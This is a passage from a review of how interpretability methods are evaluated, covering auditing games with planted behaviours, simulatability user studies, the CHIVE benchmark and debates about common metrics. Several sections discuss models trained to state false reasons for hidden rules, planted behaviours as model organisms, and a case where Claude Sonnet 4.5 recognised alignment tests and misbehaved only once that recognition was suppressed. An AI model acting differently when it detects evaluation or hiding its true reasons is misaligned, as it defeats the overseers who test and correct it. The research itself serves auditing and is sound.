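$$0\le \text{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ is the information the tool provides about the new answer beyond everything else the agent has. If the stated reason already gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool cannot help. This limit applies to an ideal user. AuditBench showed that a real agent may miss good evidence or do worse because the tool distracts it.

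### Which tools helped

The table shows the percentage of new answers that the agent predicted correctly, averaged over rules of all lengths. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten answers | No reason trained | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
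| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave false reasons or had learned none, only the two gradient-based tools helped, by roughly three to five points. Relevance patching, the better of the two, scores each field by its contribution to the answer. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

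The advantage of relevance patching was larger, at about ten points, when the agent observed only three answers instead of ten. Accuracy understates how well the tool identified the right fields, because the agent also had to work out the limits, such as 150 for horsepower. Zhong and colleagues therefore also scored the fields the agent named, using F1, which penalises both missing fields and wrong ones. For models without trained reasons, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%.

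To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores each tool gave to different fields. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% for the logit lens. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which field was being scored. For example, colour might get a high score in every model, whether or not that model's rule used it.

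The black-box baseline also depends on how well someone uses the ten answers. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that searches for rules that fit the answers and takes a majority vote among them. Without looking inside the model, it scored 78.5% on models with false reasons, about the same as the agent with relevance patching. The program has the form of the rules built in, an advantage a real auditor would not have. Even so, some of the apparent gain from seeing inside the model could come from better reasoning about its outputs.

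Zhong and colleagues then had an AI research agent try to improve on these results. Over about 25 hours it tested 78 variants, and the best was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching. This shows that Pando can give the kind of quick feedback that speech researchers had, though the agent found no new source of information.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

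Scores on these benchmarks matter mainly if they predict how well a method finds behaviours that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues doubted that scores on trojan benchmarks do, because networks tend to learn the link between a trigger and its label unusually strongly. A trojan may therefore be much easier to find than an ordinary fault.

There is now direct evidence that narrow training leaves unusual traces in language models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted facts or habits. They ran each model, and the version from before the planting, on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. If $h^{\text{after}}_{ij}$ and $h^{\text{before}}_{ij}$ are the two versions' internal values at word position $j$ of passage $i$, the average difference is

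$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{ij}-h^{\text{before}}_{ij}\right).$$

For a model trained on false facts about baking, this difference translated into words like "culinary", although the passages had nothing to do with food. An agent that could see such results identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

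White-box tools did much worse on AuditBench, but those tests used only the altered model, whereas Minder and colleagues compared it with the earlier version. Developers have earlier versions of their own models, so the comparison is realistic, but the training is less so. Every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, and a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject constantly. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference, the models got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left few traces or none. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the narrow data mostly hid the planted subject from the agent, though it sometimes also weakened the planted beliefs.

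In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. To separate the effect of the training method from the strength of the habit, they adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the habits with four white-box tools. Detection still varied greatly with the training method. Habits were often harder to detect when they had been part of the original chatbot training instead of a later addition. They were usually much harder to detect when the model had learned them by copying another model's outputs. No other ranking of the training methods held across habits, tools and models.

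Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which can make the behaviour harder to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned only to answer yes or no. These models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and a judge could often distinguish their written reasoning from the original's. In one example, a released model gave no reason when asked for one, which made the hidden rule harder to find. The damage may therefore explain some of the advantage that white-box tools had over questioning in Pando.

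Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with the same rules, using a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve more where general ability recovered more. Across 19 of the models with harmless habits, a model's score on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the logit lens revealed its habit. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain both the general ability and the logit lens results. But they weaken Zhong and colleagues' argument that a tool that fails in Pando's simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. The logit lens may do badly on Pando partly because the models are damaged, and it might do better on an undamaged model.

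The answer key is also incomplete, because a model can have faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent that discovers a real but unplanted one gets no credit. ImageNet's organisers had a similar problem with photographs of several objects, and solved it by allowing five guesses. AuditBench allows ten guesses, but the agent gets credit only if one of them is the planted behaviour.

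Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future model with a fault that nobody planted. It is reasonable to call a tool useful if it helps on all of them, but so far no white-box tool tested on AuditBench does. Researchers also need tests on behaviours that arose naturally, because every behaviour in AuditBench was planted, however the model was trained.

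## Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

If nobody planted a behaviour, there is no record of its cause to check an explanation against. But anyone with access to the model can run it on a new input and see what it does, and a good explanation should help people predict the result. Simulatability is how well someone can make such predictions. To turn it into a score, researchers compare people who have explanations with people who don't. If $f(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, $h_E(x)$ the output that people with explanations predict, and $h(x)$ the output that people without them predict, the score is

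$$P\big(h_E(x)=f(x)\big)-P\big(h(x)=f(x)\big).$$

Suppose 20 people each predict the wolf and husky classifier's output for 20 new photographs and get 260 of the 400 right, or 65%. Another 20 people first study some LIME maps and get 300 right, or 75%. The score is the gain of 10 percentage points, not the full 75%, because people reach 65% without any explanation. Even if all the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way, so the real gain could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points.

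### Keeping the comparison fair

People must predict the model's output on new inputs, because otherwise they could remember the answers. The explanation must not reveal the output either. A LIME explanation often comes with the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it next to the test input can read off the answer. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues imagine a method whose maps only encode the output. People could score 100% with it without learning anything about how the model works. The comparison group must see the same examples without the explanations, because people also learn from the examples themselves.

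A participant can do well while ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and is right about 81% of the time. Someone who judged every review correctly without considering the model would predict about 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal tested people on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so this strategy would score only 50%.

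### Predicting outputs for new and edited inputs

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Besides the film reviews, they used the Adult dataset, where a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In each test, a student worked with one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output
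- a prototype, which is a similar example that the model has learned to compare inputs with
- a series of small edits that ends by changing the output
- a combination of the other four

For forward simulation, students studied 16 examples and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. For counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, its output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

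LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (±8.8), and prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (±8.6). No other change was statistically significant. Even these two could be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance if no explanation helped. Combining all four methods changed accuracy by only 3.8 points on the reviews and 0.3 on the income data.

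One of their failures shows what an explanation can leave out. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It classified an edited version, with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other substitutions, as negative. Anchor's rule that "bittersweet" is enough for a positive output may be true, but it doesn't help predict the output for a review that lacks the word. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

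The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. The combination was among the highest rated, although it did not clearly improve accuracy. Hase and Bansal estimate that an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on the reviews, which is consistent with no relationship. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing how well people can predict the model's output.

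The order of the rounds weakens the positive results because some of the gain could come from a second look, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with graduate students.

### When people can see the whole formula

An explanation can be perfectly accurate and still fail to help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, a weighted sum of the features.

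The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One version of the formula used two features (bathrooms and floor area) and another used eight. Some participants saw the formula, others saw only its output, and the rest had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference between those groups came from how the model was presented.

People who could see the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. However, they did not follow the model's estimates more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did, even though those estimates were better than their own. The model priced the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, much too high, and people who could see the formula were less likely to correct this mistake. The formula was the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation cannot account for these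 results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload was the cause. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared among people who saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. A reanalysis of the first two experiments showed that people shown the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output. A simulatability score therefore depends on both the explanation and its readers. A high score also doesn't guarantee better decisions, since people shown the two-feature formula understood the model best but made no better decisions.

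### Saliency maps in three tasks

Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods on 1,150 people, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation, which avoids the problem of a second look. Each participant studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new pictures shown without explanations, and then did this twice more with other pictures. One group had no explanations, and another had maps of visually striking areas that do not depend on the classifier, in case any map makes people pay more attention.

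The three tasks used the familiar wolves and huskies, leaves from two plant families that non-experts struggle to tell apart, and two ImageNet categories, kit fox and red fox, that the classifier often confuses. Colin and colleagues divide accuracies instead of subtracting them. In the last session with wolves and huskies, people were right 84.1% of the time after studying Grad-CAM maps and 62.9% without explanations, a gain of 21 percentage points or a ratio of 1.34. The table gives the ratios over all three sessions, with statistically significant gains in bold.

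| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The best method for one task was not the best for another, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know which ear shape the classifier associates with which label. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the marked areas in the two categories looked more alike.

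They also compared usefulness with deletion scores and found that deletion scores predicted usefulness poorly. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. This is a problem for anyone who chooses a method by its deletion score, although the result comes from only six methods on two tasks. Deletion may be a bad measure of faithfulness, or faithful maps may be hard for people to read.

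### Why human predictors are hard to standardise

Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, which pays for only about 30 people. To measure a gain like the one in our first example to within one point, an experimenter would need about 16,000 predictions in each group, or 760 people making 21 predictions each. The real number would be higher, because people vary in skill and one person's answers are not independent. By contrast, the ImageNet challenge could separate entries less than a point apart by running a program.

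The score also depends on who takes part. Hase and Bansal chose students with some technical training because their explanations involved probabilities. Colin and colleagues recruited lay people on Mechanical Turk, and acknowledge that the most useful explanation for a novice may not be the best one for an expert. As in an auditing game, people who have learned a classifier's rule cannot help test the next method on that classifier. Colin and colleagues point out that using separate groups lets researchers add new methods later. This works only if the new participants resemble the old ones, so recruiting a new comparison group each time would be safer.

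### Language models as predictors

A language model can replace the human predictor. It doesn't get tired, it can answer each question with no memory of earlier ones, and other researchers can run the same version. In 2023, Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulatability to language models' explanations of their own answers. They tested whether an explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

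Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, use a language model to score explanations of programs that play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They used different rewards to train three players, one that seeks diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 situations, each with a question such as why the player makes a pickaxe instead of a sword. An AI agent writes an explanation. A language model, the evaluator, then derives five predictions from it, each describing a change to the game and the action the player should take in response. A program makes each change and runs the player, so the player's actions, rather than the evaluator's judgment, determine whether the prediction is correct. The score is the share of correct predictions.

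| Source of the explanation | Score with larger evaluator | Score with smaller evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Raw output of several tools | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agent that uses tools freely | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Agent with fixed steps | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Agent that also checks its claims | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The agent in the last row is Kim and colleagues' own. It divides its draft into separate claims, changes the game to test them, and removes those that fail. This method is sensible, but the benchmark scores explanations in the same way, which gives the agent an advantage like the one RISE had on deletion. The language model without tools got almost perfect ratings for fluency and relevance on the benchmark, but few of its predictions came true.

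Changing the evaluator left the same agent in the lead but cut its margin over the next best method from 0.26 to 0.11. The agent that used tools freely ranked third with the larger evaluator and fourth with the smaller one. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same evaluator. The evaluator also derives the tests for each explanation from that explanation's claims, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests. Kim and colleagues did not check experimentally whether the scores match what people can predict.

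A language model's prior knowledge can also raise the score. On three standard datasets, explanations by a language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, higher than any other method, whereas random explanations should score about 0.5. The language model could predict, for example, that glucose matters in a diabetes classifier. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each classifier and retrained it, the score fell, mainly because of the re-arrest dataset. The same problem arises when students judge film reviews without thinking about the model, so a baseline without explanations is just as necessary here.

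### CHIVE: from odd behaviour to true and false claims

Kim and colleagues trained their players to have particular preferences. CHIVE, which appeared in August 2026, instead starts from behaviour that nobody intended. It is an automatic procedure by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, and has four steps:

1. Run a language model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
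2. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether a response shows the behaviour, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, it collects 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for each one. The agent usually tries 10 to 15 edits.
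4. Have a judge model rate how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard the weaker cases.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than `max` and then adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it, and tried several edits:

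| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the mistake | Change in points | Resulting claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | – |
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% | 83 | True |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% | 30 | Neither |
| Add a comment on what they do | 73% | 13 | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | 7 | False |

Each claim has the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 points". The last column applies CHIVE's rule, which counts a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The rule leaves out changes in between because 30 responses give only a rough estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 13 points, so if the measured change is 30, the true change could easily be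 20 or 40. A measured change of 83 points, from 26 responses to one, leaves little doubt that the true change is at least 30.

These claims provide an answer key even if nobody understands the model. The agent's theory about misleading names could be partly wrong, but the counts would still show what happened when it changed the names. The false claims are also reasonably difficult, because the agent thought each edit was worth trying. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague causes, unrepeatable results or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each full investigation cost about $1.90.

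### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's internal values: activation oracles, SAE features with written descriptions, and a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe internal values in free text. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the chance that a random true claim received a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. They repeated the test with two other predictors.

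| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool gave any uplift. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. It also held after Karvonen and colleagues used another model to improve each tool's prompts and settings overnight.

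The tools changed the predictor's answer on roughly one claim in ten. The natural-language autoencoder made the predictor more likely to expect no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. In an example from an earlier run, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

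The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the possible cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the link outright for three of the 479 true claims. They hinted at it for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but the hints added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge limits to what this shows. Nobody needs a tool to answer CHIVE's questions, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result. Tools matter most when no such experiment is available, such as when a developer wants to know whether a model recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. CHIVE is a proxy for those cases and may differ from them. It also excludes steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene on the model would nearly be running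 the experiment. All three tools read internal values, and others that trace circuits or analyse weights might do better. The highest possible score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict.

The choice of predictor affected another of their experiments even more. They trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five predictors of different ability. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. They helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, which already did well from the conversation alone. The same explanations would therefore have positive uplift on a benchmark with a weak predictor and negative uplift with a strong one.

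### Why the tools do better on planted behaviours

These tools have sometimes been a great help in finding planted behaviours, although AuditBench's results were mixed. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training makes a planted behaviour stand out, and Minder and colleagues' finding that such training leaves readable traces supports this explanation. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can look at the concepts active just as its reply begins and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. With `randomNum`, however, the cause is in the prompt. A tool that reports the concept "maximum" repeats what the predictor has already read, and the predictor still has to work out whether it matters.

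An auditor also has to discover an unknown behaviour, while CHIVE's predictor is given both the behaviour and a possible cause and only has to judge whether they are connected. A tool that is good at suggesting causes would therefore get no credit for it on CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this matters much for explaining a behaviour someone has already noticed. They took four published cases in which researchers had found a cause with the natural-language autoencoder, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among each model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and published examples may be easier to guess than most.

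In Pando, gradient-based tools helped and SAE features did not. Gradients and CHIVE's claims both concern the effect of changing the input, whereas the three tools in CHIVE describe what is active inside the model. A gradient-based tool might therefore do better on CHIVE's claims, but Karvonen and colleagues would first have to decide whether using one is too close to running the experiment.

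## Whether the field should agree on a common metric

A researcher with a new interpretability method can choose among deletion curves, circuit benchmarks, auditing games and many other tests, which makes it easy to pick one that favors the method. A common metric would remove that choice, but researchers disagree about whether the field should have one. Some want competitive benchmarks. Others would judge interpretability as a natural science or by its practical uses, and some want researchers to agree on the field's aims before measuring anything.

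### Benchmarks as a check on persuasive explanations

Stephen Casper, who set the MNIST challenge, argues that a field without shared tests selects for the wrong methods. If researchers judge methods by whether their explanations make sense to people, they will favour methods that explain simple mechanisms, because those are easiest to grasp. If they publish only their best examples, the field will favour methods with an impressive best case, although engineers need tools that work on average or in the worst case. And if every team designs its own evaluation, each can pick the measure that makes its method look good.

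Orgad, Barez and colleagues blame incentives in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to show gains on an established benchmark, and those benchmarks became harder as the field moved from MNIST to ImageNet. An interpretability paper can be accepted for a novel method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

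In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper said that practical applications would also show whether the field is making progress. He wanted both basic and applied work, and thought that interpretability research in AI safety was too focused on the basic kind. He does not think that any number is better than none, and he criticises researchers who score a tool on the same quantity they trained it to optimise. He says that an earlier paper of his own also relied on convenient proxies.

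The lack of a shared benchmark can also be a reason for more caution. A benchmark like ImageNet quickly exposes bad ideas, so researchers can try many things on weak evidence and still make progress. Interpretability researchers who work the same way have no such benchmark to reveal their mistakes. *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* applied standard neuroscience methods, including ablation, to the 6502, a chip that engineers fully understand. The results looked plausible but didn't explain how the chip works. Testing methods on networks with known mechanisms, such as those in InterpBench, can catch some mistakes of this kind, but a method that scores well still needs other checks.

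### Interpretability as a natural science

In 2020 Olah and colleagues described benchmarks and user studies as standards borrowed from neighbouring fields. Researchers trained in deep learning tend to want benchmarks, and those trained in human-computer interaction tend to want user studies. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a field without a paradigm, where people do not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results.

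Olah and colleagues suggested treating a network as a biologist treats an organism, by making claims about it that an experiment could refute. Someone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. But a claim about a small circuit covers very little of what the network does. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually break down claims about the whole network into claims about circuits.

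Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, go further and warn against relying on metrics too early. They use Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation that look completely different when plotted. Averages can hide similar differences in interpretability. Suppose one SAE has 100 features whose descriptions are each right 80% of the time. Another has 60 features with perfect descriptions and 40 whose descriptions are right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Both average 80%, but only the second has descriptions anyone could rely on, provided they can tell which ones are perfect.

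Olah and Jermyn were misled in this way themselves. They tried a new penalty when training sparse dictionaries, and the summary statistics looked promising. They did not realize the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features. Careful measurement with error bars does not help if the metric lacks construct validity.

They also argue that researchers can use one number to choose between two known theories, but not to find a theory that nobody has thought of. A nineteenth-century physicist comparing explanations of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion. In a young field, they would rather look for patterns too detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument, such as the cells that Robert Hooke saw through a microscope or the curve of positive weights between two curve detectors.

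Such a pattern shows that something is there, but people can still disagree about what it means. Olah and Jermyn accept that it is easy to fool oneself with qualitative work, and that the rich structure in a saliency map may come from the photograph. Features that look meaningful call for the same caution, since SAEs find easily described features even in random networks. Falsifiable claims also need measurement eventually. When Olah and colleagues set a curve detector's weights by hand, it behaved much like the original, and anyone who doubted that the match was close enough would have to ask for a number. But that number could be specific to the claim, so the field could work this way without a common metric.

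### Usefulness as evidence

An insight can be true but unimportant. Marks (2025), in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, imagines a researcher who discovers that a rare numerical error makes GPT-2's internal values for the phrase "tough luck" too large by a factor of 1.00001. The researcher could measure the error very precisely and still have no use for it.

To guard against false and trivial insights, he wants researchers to try their methods on downstream applications, meaning tasks whose goals can be stated without reference to interpretability, such as making a model more honest rather than finding the circuit for a behaviour. The method should also outperform the best alternative that uses the same data and access to the model. For honesty, alternatives include telling the model to be honest and training it further on the honesty data.

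Marks's own work shows how hard it is to be sure that a method beats the alternatives. He and his colleagues developed SHIFT, which stops a classifier from relying on gender when it predicts people's professions from their biographies. SHIFT finds the units in the network that seem related to gender and ablates them. They compared it with the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier works about as well. He says he will worry that SHIFT is just a fancy way to delete words until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails.

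Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. They had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity, and now think this slowed them down. They could not say how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what reducing it would let anyone do. They learned more by testing a prediction, which proved mostly false, that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data.

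The team no longer pursues complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now measures its work with proxy tasks, which give objective feedback and stand in for a larger goal such as making advanced AI safe. In one of its examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition, which did not require a complete account of the model, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nobody knows the true rate, so the 8% may be wrong, but the example does show that the tool raised the measured rate as expected.

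*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports this approach overall, objects that it does not explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task had stopped tracking the larger goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that understanding and intervention can't be measured separately for long, because the measure of intervention crowds out the measure of understanding. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post asks whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replies that most progress comes from modest practical steps. Both may be right, but the first point is a reason not to judge every project by its usefulness, and Marks recommends that test only for some.

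Choosing a task is also difficult. In a follow-up, *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks argues that if people can easily detect a problem from the model's behaviour, standard machine learning handles it better than interpretability does. Interpretability is therefore best tested on problems that are hard to see, and it is also hard to check whether a method has solved them. Testers can plant a hidden problem instead, but it may not resemble a natural one.

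### Definitions and purposes first

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that the field should have decided what an explanation is for before producing methods. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined any goal of explanation and only 11% included a user study. These figures are rough, since the model agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

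They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either assumed faithfulness or not tested it. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten mentioned rigorous research. Even so, 26 found the method moderately or significantly helpful. That may reflect real benefits, but Hase and Bansal's students also gave high ratings to explanations that did not clearly help them.

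Moshkovitz and colleagues defend asking interpretability to start with definitions, even though deep learning succeeded without waiting for a theory. They argue that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because accuracy kept improving on its benchmarks. This argument supports benchmarks at least as much as definitions. ImageNet's makers chose a task for which people could write down the right answers, without first defining vision.

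Definitions matter more when there is no such list of answers. More experiments cannot show whether sufficiency or comprehensiveness is the right test of faithfulness, because somebody first has to decide which claim the explanation makes. Moshkovitz and colleagues also limit their criticism to methods that are supposed to be useful to particular people, and exempt research whose main aim is a scientific understanding of deep learning. They therefore disagree with Olah less than their title suggests.

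### Aims and maturity

Much of the disagreement is about whether interpretability should produce understanding or practical benefits. A false explanation that helps a doctor catch errors is useful but doesn't produce understanding, so one score cannot measure both. Different users also need different information. A developer trying to remove a fault needs to know which part of the model to change, while an auditor may only need to know that the fault exists.

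Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, defends the field's practical record without asking for a common test. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) reports that Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method in 2013 to find a network that set a record on ImageNet. More recently, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated sequences led to better designs for another type of language model. These are good examples, but a list of successes does not show how often interpretability research produces nothing useful.

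Potts concedes that he has no comparable success in AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step involved circuit analysis. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for the longer term. He would like the field to keep working in a "creative, chaotic way" while producing more results that people outside it care about.

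People also disagree about whether the field is ready for a common metric. Olah and Jermyn expect trustworthy metrics to emerge as a field matures, whereas Orgad and colleagues treat the lack of agreed standards as part of what keeps interpretability immature. The history of speech recognition somewhat supports the second view, because DARPA introduced shared tests when that field was short of money and trust. But speech researchers had correct answers to test against, and interpretability's lack of them is probably a bigger obstacle than its immaturity.

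### What happens when people optimise the score

A metric that ranks today's methods well may stop doing so once people compete on it. Suppose a score for saliency maps adds their accuracy and smoothness. Among existing methods, accuracy varies by 20 points and smoothness by only 4, so the ranking mostly reflects accuracy. Then one team discovers that a simple blur adds 30 points of smoothness, and its method now ranks first even if its maps are the least accurate.

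If every team applies the blur, each score rises by 30 points and the old ranking returns, but all the maps are now blurrier than their makers would otherwise have wanted. Hardt's defence of rankings relies on this kind of shared error. The old ranking doesn't return if only some methods can use the blur, for instance because others explain an output in words.

ImageNet had similar risks, but Recht and colleagues could check for overfitting by collecting new photographs and having people label them. New inputs are a weaker check for explanations, because researchers usually have to score the results with the same questionable metric. A common metric would therefore be safest if researchers regularly compared it with something independent, such as planted faults or people's predictions, and were willing to drop it when the results diverged.

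### Five dimensions instead of one score

Barez and colleagues propose a standard way to report results. They point out that SAEs, circuits and difference-in-means can all be used to steer a model, but people judge SAEs by reconstruction, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and difference-in-means by how much it changes the output. To make such methods comparable, they would evaluate each on five dimensions:

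| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the claimed importances match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which the components have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between random seeds |
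| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance after ablation |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's ability to predict outputs |

The formulas for causal validity compare the model's performance before and after an ablation. Let $f$ be the model, $M$ a measure of how well it performs, $S$ the components that supposedly produce the behaviour, and $\bar S$ all the others. An arrow means that the components on its left receive replacement values $\tilde h$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over inputs that should produce the behaviour. Then

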